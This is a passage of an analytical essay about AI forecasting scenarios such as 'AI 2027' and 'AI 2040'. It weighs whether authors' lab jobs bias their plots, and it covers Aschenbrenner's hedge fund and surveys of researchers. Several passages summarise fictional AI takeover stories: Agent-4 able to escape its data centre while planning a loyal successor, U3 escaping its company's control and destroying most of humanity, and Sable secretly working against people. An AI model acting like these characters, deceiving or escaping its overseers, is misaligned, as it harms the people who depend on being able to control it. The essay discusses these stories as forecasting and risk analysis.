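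Gyges makes a stronger argument about the scale of the danger and the remedy in the story. Agent-4 is far cleverer than the people watching it and could escape its data centre, but it stays there while the safety team collects evidence. Gyges calls this a threat that moves at the speed of bureaucracy. The remedy is for executives to listen somewhat more to their safety staff, which he considers absurdly small when the product might kill everyone. OpenBrain even sells the public a model that outside testers think could help amateurs make a bioweapon, relying on the model's safeguards to stop them. A story like this makes people in safety and governance jobs important, and Kokotajlo had held such a job.

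A commenter who annotated the critique reasonably replied that escaping would have put Agent-4's plan for a loyal successor at risk for little gain. One of the authors partly agreed with the wider complaint that events in the story stay too normal. He wrote that the arrival of superintelligence would probably be insane in ways nobody had yet imagined, so they couldn't include them.

### Nanda's reply and the rejoinder

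The best-known objection came from Neel Nanda, who then led a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models. He admitted that he hadn't read the whole critique, but called the charge of pro-OpenAI bias ridiculous. Most of the main authors had never worked at OpenAI or any other lab. Kokotajlo had, but he held broadly similar views years before he joined, which Nanda knew from Kokotajlo's writing and from conversations at the time. Nanda did not share all of those views, but thought they had been better predictions of the future than his own. He also pointed to the equity Kokotajlo had been willing to give up. He found it arrogant to assume that people disagree with you because of their background, when they often have reasons.

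Nanda is a useful witness because he had heard Kokotajlo's opinions before OpenAI could have influenced them, and as an employee of a rival lab he had no motive to defend OpenAI. But he is also an insider and moves in some of the same circles.

Gyges accepted that Kokotajlo had known the theory of recursive self-improvement long before 2022. But he wrote that "AI 2027" tells one of many possible stories about AI that improves itself, with a particular technical path and business environment, and a company that closely resembles OpenAI and follows something like its strategy. He thought it unlikely that Kokotajlo had held views that specific before he joined OpenAI. He also rejected some readers' suggestion that OpenBrain could be Google DeepMind, because Google has plenty of cash and could keep a dangerous model for its own use without needing to sell it.

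The resignation did not change his mind either. People who quit publicly usually have a specific grievance, and someone with a grievance against OpenAI will probably tell a story about OpenAI.

This narrows the dispute to something readers can check, since Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario shows what he thought before OpenAI hired him. But Gyges weakened his own case by conceding that he would have made basically the same criticism if Kokotajlo had never worked at OpenAI, and that more people probably believe OpenAI's version of the future outside the company than inside it. If so, the distortion doesn't come from working at the lab, and the whole field could share it, including the four co-authors with no lab job. Their employment histories rebut the accusation that they were loyal to an employer, but don't show that they reached their views independently.

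### Shared errors and silent leavers

Agreement among people who share their sources is worth less than it looks, and a standard formula gives an idea of how much less. Suppose *n* witnesses each estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance *s*², and any two errors have correlation *r*. The average of their estimates then has variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent witnesses has variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

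*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If ten hypothetical witnesses have errors that correlate at 0.6, they count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent witnesses. A hundred would count as only 1.66, and no number of them could count as more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the correlation were 0.1, ten witnesses would count as more than five independent ones.

Kokotajlo and colleagues collected comments from more than a hundred people. Gyges offered to bet that OpenAI was the institution best represented among them, which he called a somewhat educated guess. Nobody outside the project can say how correlated the reviewers' errors were, and the 0.6 correlation that reduces a hundred reviewers to 1.66 is only an illustration. The formula also concerns shared errors, not shared opinions. If a hundred people agree because they have all read the same sound evidence, they are right, and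 a sceptic gains nothing by counting them as 1.66 people. But a reader can't tell from the number of reviewers whether they share sound evidence or the same errors.

Gyges's remark about people who quit loudly points to a second problem, a selection effect. That is a distortion that arises because the people heard from are not typical of the group they come from. Consider another invented example. Of 100 people who leave a lab, 20 expect a fast takeoff and 80 don't. Suppose that 10% of the first 20 publish their views, and only 0.5% of the other 80. The expected number of published views is

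20 × 0.10 = 2 for a fast takeoff, and

80 × 0.005 = 0.4 against it.

The published views therefore run 5 to 1 in favour of a fast takeoff, although the former employees are 4 to 1 against it and everyone in the example is honest. The skew depends on the ratio between the two groups' publication rates, here 20, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 5 to 1.

The real ratio is unknown, but there are good reasons to think it is above one. Former employees who believe the world will change completely within three years have an urgent reason to write 165 pages about it. Those who left for unrelated reasons and expect AI to be a useful technology with some awkward side effects don't, and few people would read their essays. Legal agreements may push the ratio in either direction. A non-disparagement clause deters critics of the company, many of whom expect a fast takeoff, while the equity attached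 to it rewards everyone for keeping quiet.

### Judging the forecast by its argument

Another reply is that it doesn't matter who wrote a forecast, because readers can examine the reasons given for its claims. Nanda's last point is close to this. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My AI Predictions for 2027* similarly thinks it more fruitful to analyse the data "AI 2027" relies on than to argue over whether it's "all just vibes". The data come from the research organisation METR, which measures a model's time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that the model can complete half the time.

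The best example of this approach is a critique by titotal, a physicist who writes under that pseudonym. In June 2025 he took apart the model behind the scenario's date for the superhuman coder. One version of the model extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough. It allows for the possibility that the trend speeds up, with each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time *T*, then *k* doublings take

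*T*(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*k*−1)) = 10*T*(1 − 0.9^*k*).

The total time for *k* doublings never exceeds 10*T*, so the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date. titotal objected that the starting point then has very little influence on the forecast. For example, if *T* is five months, ten doublings take 33 months and multiply the horizon by about a thousand. Twenty doublings take 44 months and thirty take 48. If a forecast requires ten doublings from today's horizon, starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter would delay it by less than a year, and starting from one a million times shorter would delay it by 15 months. On an ordinary exponential trend, the same changes would add 50 and 100 months.

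Lifland, who led the work on that forecast, accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the model. He defended the accelerating trend as a possibility. He and his colleagues had argued that later doublings should be easier than early ones, because people don't need a wholly new set of skills to go from a one-year project to a two-year one. And an AI that could do everything a skilled human can, over any length of time, would have no finite horizon, so if such a system is ever built, the trend must have accelerated at some point. That supports eventual acceleration, but it doesn't show that acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

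Anyone with some algebra can follow this exchange without knowing where either man has worked. It also made progress, unlike the argument about bias. A smaller exchange in the comments on Gyges's critique made progress too. He had taken OpenBrain's 1.5-fold speed-up to be an advantage over its competitors, and offered to bet any amount that it wouldn't happen. The annotator pointed him to the scenario's definition. Gyges said he had missed it and withdrew the point, but still doubted that coding assistants would deliver even the speed-up as defined.

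An "AI 2027" co-author has asked critics to publish their own scenarios so that readers can compare them. Anyone who judges forecasts by such comparisons should also disregard Aschenbrenner's claim to belong to the few hundred people who can see what is coming, because it argues from biography in his favour, just as the charge of distortion argues from biography against former lab employees.

But evidence can settle only part of an argument about the future. METR's data didn't determine the 10% or how likely the trend was to accelerate. The authors chose those values, so readers who want to use the forecast have to decide how good the authors' judgement is. The authors also guessed that humans would need 3.5 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and they decided how OpenBrain's executives respond to a warning. The summary that Manuel reposted lists "previous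 forecasting successes" among the inputs to the scenario. Readers can compare those old predictions with what happened, but they can't check what Kokotajlo learned at OpenAI.

Aschenbrenner's account of lab security is a harder case. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, reports that he wrote a memo at OpenAI calling its protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient", and that he believes this memo was the real reason for his dismissal. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure and that it disagrees with many of his later claims. "Situational Awareness" has a chapter on the same complaint. Its readers can't inspect OpenAI's defences. Aschenbrenner had seen them from the inside but had also fallen out with the company over them, so his biography gives readers reason both to take his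 account seriously and to be cautious about it.

### Aschenbrenner's hedge fund

Aschenbrenner gains if other people believe him, an incentive that none of Gyges's channels quite covers. According to Goldman, he launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, at the same time as the essays. It bought shares in companies that would profit from an AI boom, such as chipmakers and power suppliers, and bet against industries that might lag behind. Its early backers included Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison, and the investor Nat Friedman. On a podcast tied to the launch, Aschenbrenner said that if the markets priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x".

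The fund was managing more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that it gained 439% in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’* puts its size at around $45 billion at the start of July, and Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* says $40 billion. To reach $45 billion through a 439% gain alone, the fund must have begun the year with more than $8 billion, so new money, very high returns in late 2025 or borrowing must explain part of the growth.

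AI stocks fell sharply in July, and Aschenbrenner's fund lost around 67% in the month. According to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*, the fund held shares worth 1.6 times its own capital, along with bets against other shares equal to its capital. A 42% fall in the shares it owned would therefore have wiped out two thirds of its capital. Two of its holdings, the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia, fell by between 55% and 65%, while some of the software companies it had bet against rose by as much as 50%. The Currency's *Situational Awareness Down 67% in July in AI Stock Rout*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report, says that the fund sold most of its stocks to the investment firm Citadel as it raced to find cash for its lenders. Sen and Saini (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw the letter in which Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had come closer to permanent loss "than is acceptable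 to us".

The dollar figures for the loss are rough. The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion* gives one figure, but 67% of $45 billion is about $30 billion. The percentages in the investor letters are more consistent. A gain of 439% followed by a third-quarter loss of 65% leaves an investor from January with about 1.89 times the original money, which matches the 88.5% gain the fund reported for the year to September. Someone who invested on 1 July had 35 cents left of every dollar by the end of September.

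These losses are little evidence about whether AGI is near. A fund manager can be right about the technology and still go bust by borrowing too much or buying too early, and the chip makers' shares could fall for many reasons unrelated to research automation. The losses are some evidence of how Aschenbrenner handles uncertainty, because someone who lets a bad month endanger the whole fund has bet as if such a month were very unlikely. He has since conceded roughly this. Mint quotes him as writing that the fund "should never have been at risk" and that the responsibility was his.

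In late November Aschenbrenner sent investors a 167-page letter, longer than his original essays. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that forecast. Mint adds that he expects Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to automate 95% of the company's research by November 2027, and expects three years' worth of progress in 2027. He thinks Anthropic's revenue could be running at $1.2 trillion a year by the end of 2027, or at $420 billion under heavy restrictions. IBTimes UK compares this with analysts' consensus of $130 billion for the whole of 2027. His figures are run rates, which scale the latest sales up to a full year, but that difference in measurement can't explain a gap of this size.

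Anthropic is one of the fund's largest bets. Aschenbrenner is also married to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, placed the wedding days after the fund nearly collapsed. Aschenbrenner estimates that heavy restrictions on AI would remove 65% of the revenue he projects for Anthropic. Readers who want advice on whether governments should slow AI down ought to know that.

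The letter recommends SharonAI, a little-known company that rents out computing power, and Hindustan Times reports that the company's shares rose by more than 50% after the letter circulated. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reports that the fund held more than $440 million of the stock at the end of September, before it fell 58% in October. If the fund still owned the stock when the letter circulated, it gained within days from a forecast that nobody can check for at least a year. Kokotajlo gets nothing comparable when readers believe "AI 2027". A public that took the scenario seriously might well support rules that reduced the value of any OpenAI shares he still holds.

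Aschenbrenner can be defended too. Almost all of his net worth is in the fund, a spokesperson told Goldman, so his mistakes have hurt him as well as his investors. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, describes the fund as a way to be taken seriously in finance by "literally putting my money where my mouth is". Aschenbrenner also seems to have held his views before he made the investments. A former colleague remembered an all-staff talk at OpenAI that previewed themes from the essays. Some other former colleagues wondered whether he had been preparing the fund while he still worked there, but Goldman reports this only as speculation. Since July he has removed the fund's borrowing and begun looking for a chief risk officer. Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* quotes his verdict that many predictions came true, "and yet we also learned how wrong we could be".

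The stake is good evidence that Aschenbrenner believes what he writes, but it also gives him a financial reason not to change his mind. A forecaster without a fund who announces that his median has moved two years later risks only some embarrassment. If Aschenbrenner did the same, he would push down the price of whatever his fund still owned. He has described this effect to investors, saying that as they came to connect particular stocks with the fund in July, selling pressure on those stocks grew until it resembled a bank run.

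### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a pattern that may explain why conviction on this scale is possible. His book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) is a history of nuclear missile guidance systems. Nobody had ever fired these missiles at their real targets, so claims about their accuracy depended on test flights elsewhere and a great deal of modelling. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions had gone into them, and they had doubts. Opponents of the missile programme and people committed to rival weapons had doubts as well. The officials and managers who were committed to the missiles, and who used the figures without producing them, had the fewest doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty dips in the middle when plotted against people's distance from the work of producing the figures.

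Aschenbrenner's position in 2026 is close to the bottom of MacKenzie's certainty trough, because he has committed nearly all his wealth to AI and no longer does research at a lab. A specialist in AI governance told Goldman that the essays took what was already common wisdom inside the labs and packaged it well, and MacKenzie's account suggests that doubts get lost in that kind of packaging. Douglas, who does the research, stated the same idea to Goldman as a conditional, saying that "if we believe that the trend line will continue", we end up in some pretty wild places. He admired his friend Aschenbrenner's willingness to bet on it.

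Kokotajlo is harder to place. As a governance researcher he used other people's technical results more than he produced any, which would put him in the trough while he was at OpenAI. MacKenzie would expect him to develop doubts after he broke with the company. He did come to doubt that OpenAI could be trusted, but he remained confident that the technology will be powerful. MacKenzie's opponents of the missile programme had no reason to overrate the missiles, whereas someone who thinks AI could kill everybody has to believe that it will be powerful.

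The pattern also has exceptions. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers, argued in 2005 that people who build a model can be too attached to it to see its faults, and that some scientists who work with observations judge it better. Coxon doesn't fit the trough well, since he worked on the models himself and still resigned in alarm. If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, the researchers who run the experiments should on average give longer timelines for research automation, with less confidence, than the executives, investors and policy staff around them.

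## Whether the one-company plot comes from the authors' jobs

A one-company plot is a scenario in which a single leading developer's internal decisions determine the outcome. If Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI led him to write one, the scenario he wrote before the job should differ from those he wrote afterward, and people who never worked at a lab should write such plots less often than former employees.

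### The scenario Kokotajlo wrote before the job

Kokotajlo was working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit research group, when he published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, the year before he joined OpenAI. He wrote an imagined history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 by taking the previous years as given.

No company leads in this story. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have giant models of about the same size in 2022. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, each with its own AI for censorship and propaganda. The US and China fight over chips, but governments hardly regulate AI, and their rules against AI propaganda are patchy and often unenforced. Western politicians have grown up on the same propaganda as everyone else, so they can't agree on anything.

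Company politics comes up once, in an aside about some chief executives who try to stop their chatbots from encouraging higher taxes or regulation. Many of their employees resist, and each side wins some of the battles. In "AI 2027", by contrast, a quarrel between staff and executives decides whether humanity survives.

Nobody in the 2021 story takes a decisive step, because Kokotajlo stopped before the takeoff. In a note he added after ChatGPT came out, he explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027. He expected the singularity, a period of change too fast for people to follow, between 2027 and 2029. He had found the takeover difficult to write about and wanted to publish the earlier years online first. In the introduction that Manuel reposted, he says he "chickened out".

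So Kokotajlo expected a fast takeoff before he worked at a lab, as Nanda said. The essay doesn't show whether he also expected one company to dominate it. He knew the question, since he complains at the start that people discuss the future in abstractions such as "multipolar vs. unipolar takeoff", meaning a takeoff that leaves power with many actors or with one. But the part he published covers only the years before AI starts to speed up AI research, when a small lead matters much less than it does afterwards. In the opening chapters of "AI 2027", which also come before the speed-up, several companies likewise spend heavily on data centres.

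His timelines had shortened since 2021, and he also wrote in the note that "the bulk" of the change came from public information, not from things he saw at OpenAI. This suggests that some of the change came from his work there, but readers can't tell how much.

### How the 2021 predictions turned out

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo year by year. Kokotajlo's best predictions were about the technology and the money behind it. He expected that by 2023 training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and bring in enough revenue to recoup the cost in about a year. Collier points out that OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $2 billion at the end of 2023. For 2025, Kokotajlo predicted that making models bigger would go out of fashion, and that developers would instead let them run longer before answering,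 in what he called "bureaucracies", where several copies of a model pass notes to one another and check each other's work, much like today's agent frameworks. He predicted that AI assistants would finally become useful in 2026.

He did worse on politics. He had expected AI propaganda to transform public debate by 2026, with a religious coalition running its own email client, social network and payment system. He told Collier he had basically missed this one, although he thinks the effect could be larger than anyone can see. He also wrongly expected new factories to relieve the chip shortage in 2024. Collier says nearly all of them ran late and the shortage got worse.

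Some of Kokotajlo's predictions had the right event in the wrong year. Astral Codex Ten notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not 2024, and that AI reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2022, not 2025. Kokotajlo also expected companies to create agents by training language models on games like this, but they used coding, mathematics and web research.

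Collier suggested that people who expect fast progress in AI underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, citing his prediction that there would be no self-driving cars. That prediction was also wrong, since driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in San Francisco by August 2023, a year in which his story has the technology making no progress. But the error supports his point, because a forecaster who was always too optimistic about physical things would not have made it.

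The grading was lenient. Kokotajlo graded his own predictions with an interviewer who called them "frighteningly accurate", and he admitted that the ones about chip factories included too few numbers to judge. He thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right. Still, very few people published anything so specific in 2021, and he did very well at predicting the order in which abilities would arrive (chatbots, then models that reason in notes to themselves, then agents).

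Kokotajlo was therefore skilled at extrapolating the technology before OpenAI hired him. His weakest predictions were about what governments, companies and political movements would do with it, and the one-company plot is a prediction of that kind. The 2021 essay gives readers good reason to trust the account of agents in "AI 2027", but much less reason to trust its account of the Oversight Committee. Kokotajlo told Collier that "AI 2027" might be the harder forecast because it contains more technological transitions.

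### The scenario in which governments decide

In "AI 2027", which Kokotajlo co-wrote after leaving OpenAI, a committee of executives and officials takes the decisive vote. Fifteen months later, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", in which governments make the decision. Tremlett (2026), in *AI 2040*, lists the authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. According to the AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, the title refers to the year superintelligence arrives after the American and Chinese governments delay it from 2030.

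In this story, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the winner, whom the authors don't identify, offers China a joint system of regulation. Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both are trying to cheat. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander explains how it would work. The two governments take control of the new chip supply, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make chips. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and finding data centres, which are hard to hide because they are the size of small cities. Then they move the chips to licensed sites where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5% of the chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion.

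Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models under this system, but they have to share their algorithms and can't exceed a ceiling on ability that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s everyone stops at AIs about as capable as the best human experts and spends years using them to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible, and that he wants other companies and countries to catch up with the leaders.

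"AI 2040" is a recommendation, and the authors give it or something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening, so it doesn't necessarily mean they have changed their minds about the one-company plot. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Zvi, 2026) sets out the alternatives the authors consider. Plan C, in which the leading country uses up its lead to buy time for safety work, is roughly the story of "AI 2027". Plan D is an unrestrained race, and Kokotajlo said in an interview with Lawfare that until recently the companies were basically promising to follow it. So his view of what happens when governments do nothing may not have changed much.

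His view of who could prevent it may have changed more. In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", OpenBrain catches its own AI, and the government helps mainly by giving the company its rivals' compute. In "AI 2040", two governments impose the slowdown, and the authors expect "strong opposition" from the leading AI companies, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Gyges had complained that the only remedy in "AI 2027" was for executives to listen to their safety staff, but that complaint doesn't apply to "AI 2040".

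The difference could mean that OpenAI's influence on Kokotajlo was fading, but it could equally come from the change of purpose, since people recommending a policy naturally give the leading role to whoever makes policy. Even so, private companies remain. A commenter on the announcement found it odd that none of the options had the American government simply taking the companies over, because he thought that was the most popular promise a candidate could make.

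### Authors with and without lab jobs

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a one-company plot eight years before "AI 2027". A secret group inside a large company, the Omega Team, builds an AI named Prometheus whose one great strength is programming AI systems. Prometheus redesigns itself several times in a day. The Omegas use it to earn money from online piecework, then from films, then from inventions sold through front companies. They buy news channels, steer politics in many countries and end up running the world. No rival comes close to them, so the outcome depends on their own plan.

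Josh Clymer was a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI, when he published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025. In the story, a company called OpenEye hands more and more of its research to its models until one of them, U3, escapes the company's control and destroys most of humanity. Clymer did not work at an AI company, but Redwood had published a joint study with Anthropic two months earlier.

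*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a similar story in its middle section. A company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable, which escapes and works against humanity while Galvanic believes its product is a success. Soares was once a software engineer at Google, but neither author had a job building AI at a lab.

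The last two stories fit the definition of a one-company plot less well than *Life 3.0*. In both, one company creates the danger, but the AI makes the decisive moves, and arguments among the staff have little effect on the ending. By contrast, the outcome of "AI 2027" depends on a memo, a leak and a vote.

The scenario that differs most from the others is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, released in February 2026 by Citrini Research, which publishes investment analysis. In it, AI agents become good enough to replace office workers, so firms cut staff and spend the savings on more AI. The people who lose their jobs spend less, which pushes other firms to cut costs in the same way, and the markets fall. It hardly matters which lab is ahead, since any firm can buy the agents. This is some evidence that writers' jobs affect their plots, because the investors who wrote this scenario made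 it about markets.

Former lab researchers have told other stories too. Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 and in April published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which no single lab is responsible for the failure. AI spreads through factories, finance and armies because every company and country fears falling behind. After each accident people apply a fix that improves the measured results, until the measurements stop reflecting what is happening. Kokotajlo recommended Christiano's stories in his own 2021 essay, although he wished they had dates and numbers.

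Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left for the second time in February 2024, doesn't expect a sudden takeoff. He told Patel in October 2025, before the rapid progress of 2026, that AGI was about a decade away and that he expected AI to blend into the economy's usual growth of about 2% a year. His job was much closer to building the models than Kokotajlo's, so his forecast shows that daily technical work at OpenAI doesn't lead everyone to expect a fast takeoff.

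Richard Ngo is the closest comparison to Kokotajlo, because he worked on governance at OpenAI in the same years, after a research job at DeepMind. According to Zvi, Ngo helped to improve "AI 2040" and then criticised its framing. He found it hard to tell which events the authors were recommending and which they had included for realism. He wanted a slower handover to AI, and he expected disruptions other than a race with China to matter more. Boaz Barak, who still works at OpenAI, said he loved the push to share research and spread access to AI. Neither man's reaction suggests that his job had taught him to put a single company at the centre.

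| Work | Author's lab job by then | Developers that matter | Who takes the decisive step | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* (2021) | None | At least four | Nobody (stops before takeoff) | Fight over chips, hardly regulate |
| "AI 2027" (2025) | Kokotajlo: governance, OpenAI; co-authors: none listed | One leader, rivals months behind | A committee of executives and officials | Late partner of the company |
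| "AI 2040" (2026) | Kokotajlo: as above | Several, in several countries | The American president and China's leaders | Control the pace |
| "Situational Awareness" (2024) | Aschenbrenner: technical safety, OpenAI | A few labs, then a state project | The American government | Takes over |
| Christiano's story (2021) | Technical safety, OpenAI | Many | Nobody | Compete, and lose their grip slowly |
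| Karpathy's forecast (2025) | Technical, OpenAI | Many | Nobody | No special part |
| *Life 3.0* (2017) | None | One | The company's secret team | Lose power to it |
| Clymer's story (2025) | None at the time | One | The AI | React too late |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | None building AI | One | The AI | React too late |
| Citrini's scenario (2026) | None (investors) | Any | Nobody (firms and markets) | Slow to respond to the slump |

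A single company's AI decides the outcome in four of the ten works, and only one of the four has an author with a lab job. A lab job is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for writing such a plot. It could still make one more likely, but ten works are too few to tell.

### Older theory, storytelling and co-authors

The idea that the first system to improve itself might leave everyone else behind is much older than the labs. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the feedback loop of self-improvement in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky developed the idea in the 2000s, and in 2008 he debated with the economist Robin Hanson whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world. The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence* argued that the leading project could gain a decisive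 strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the world, if the takeoff was fast compared with the project's lead over its nearest rival.

A fast takeoff magnifies any lead that already exists, though it doesn't require a single leader. If the leader is *L* months ahead and its research speed-up is *s*, it makes *L* × *s* months of ordinary algorithmic progress in those *L* months. A three-month lead is then worth three months of ordinary progress when *s* is 1, 30 months when *s* is 10, and twelve and a half years when *s* is 50, the figure for Agent-4. This assumes that the speed-up lasts for the whole period, that rivals can't copy the leader, and that there is that much progress left to make. Anyone who believes in a fast takeoff therefore has a reason to write about the leading company, wherever they have worked.

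The theory also explains the outsiders' use of the one-company plot better than their jobs do. Yudkowsky helped create the theory, Clymer and Tegmark work among people who take it seriously, and Larsen did research at Yudkowsky's institute before he co-wrote "AI 2027". But Christiano and Ngo know the theory just as well and don't put a single company at the centre of their scenarios.

The one-company plot may come partly from what is easy to tell as a story. The 2021 essay opens with a remark by Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood Research, that he couldn't write a consistent trajectory for "anything except a ridiculously fast takeoff". A fast takeoff has few characters and is over soon, whereas a slow one involves thousands of firms over decades.

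Kokotajlo's method may also favour a lasting leader. He told Lawfare that at each point he and his co-authors wrote down the most likely continuation. If the leading company has an 80% chance of still being ahead three months later, a writer who always picks the likelier outcome will keep the same leader to the end, even though the chance of no change over eight quarters is only 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The 80% is invented, but the same thing happens whenever the leader is more likely than not to stay ahead for another quarter. The method preserves whatever situation the authors start with, so Kokotajlo got several equal companies when he started from 2021 and one leader when his team started from 2025. By then OpenAI was the most famous AI company in the world, so a writer did not need to have worked there to start the story with a company like it.

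The co-authors make it even harder to isolate the effect of Kokotajlo's job. He wrote the 2021 essay alone, "AI 2027" with four others, and "AI 2040" with five. Larsen led the work on "AI 2040", according to Lawfare. Its default date of 2030 is Larsen's median, which is later than Kokotajlo's. Alexander wrote much of the prose of "AI 2027" but contributed less to "AI 2040", which doesn't list him as an author. Any difference between "AI 2027" and "AI 2040" could come from these changes.

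### What ten works can show

This comparison was meant to find counterexamples, so the proportions in the table aren't evidence about scenarios in general. Someone looking for insiders with one-company plots would have picked a different ten. The cases also aren't independent. Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote three of them, and Greenblatt, who co-wrote "AI 2040", is chief scientist at Redwood, where Clymer worked.

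A proper test would need many more scenarios. Suppose that 60% of those by former lab employees had one-company plots, against 30% of those by other people, which would be a large difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.3² ≈ 39

scenarios in each group, all chosen without regard to their plots. Former lab employees have probably not published 39 detailed scenarios between them.

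The job is still a good explanation for a narrower feature, the conflict between safety staff and executives. Of the four one-company stories, only "AI 2027" depends on such a conflict, and only "AI 2027" has an author who had been through one. For the one-company plot, the most useful evidence would be Kokotajlo's unfinished draft of 2027, which he wrote before OpenAI hired him and has never published. The case that OpenAI changed his story would be much stronger if several companies are still level when the takeover begins in that draft, and would mostly fail if one company is already in front.

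## How well lab staff and former staff judge research automation

The dates in "AI 2027" depend mostly on how much a lab's own AI speeds up its research. Lab staff may misjudge this speed-up, even though they work with these systems all day and ought to have a better view of it than anyone else. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well people's impressions of AI's help match its measured effect.

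### What lab researchers and academics expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at a leading lab (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic), four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. All eleven current and former lab employees were research scientists, so the interviews offer no evidence about people in governance jobs like Kokotajlo's.

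The interview participants mostly agreed about the next few years, and 17 described AI moving gradually from coding help to doing research by itself. They disagreed about what would happen then. Most current lab researchers saw a clear path from existing systems to automated research through incremental improvements, while academics more often thought it would take new breakthroughs. There were only four former lab researchers, the group closest to the people who write takeoff scenarios, and their views were mixed.

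Field and colleagues describe this split without giving counts, and some participants didn't fit it. Sixteen transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, but only 14 participants had never worked at a leading lab, so at least two of the doubters were current or former lab researchers. One current lab researcher expected change to be "much more gradual" than the all-or-nothing picture suggests, while a professor said he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

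The participants had several explanations for the split. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had heard the arguments against fast progress every two years and watched them turn out false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where researchers who raise the possibility of an intelligence explosion risk looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that labs answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. Some lab researchers mentioned that strong believers tend to leave universities for labs. If that is common, lab researchers would expect faster progress than academics even if nobody learned anything after changing jobs. Field and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they can't separate this effect from the benefit of seeing the systems early.

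When participants based their forecasts on something measurable, it was often public. Four of them mentioned the time horizon that METR publishes. One current lab researcher assumed, for planning purposes, that it would keep doubling about every four months, and thought it might need another five doublings to reach 40 hours. Five doublings at that rate take 20 months, so the horizon would reach 40 hours in spring 2027, a projection anyone could make from METR's chart.

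### How many expected labs to keep their best models

Field and colleagues give two different figures for internal deployment. In the abstract, they report that 17 of the 25 participants expected AI with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. In the body, they report that only 20 participants addressed the question clearly. Ten expected labs to keep models that can speed up AI research internal, four expected public release, and six gave a nuanced answer.

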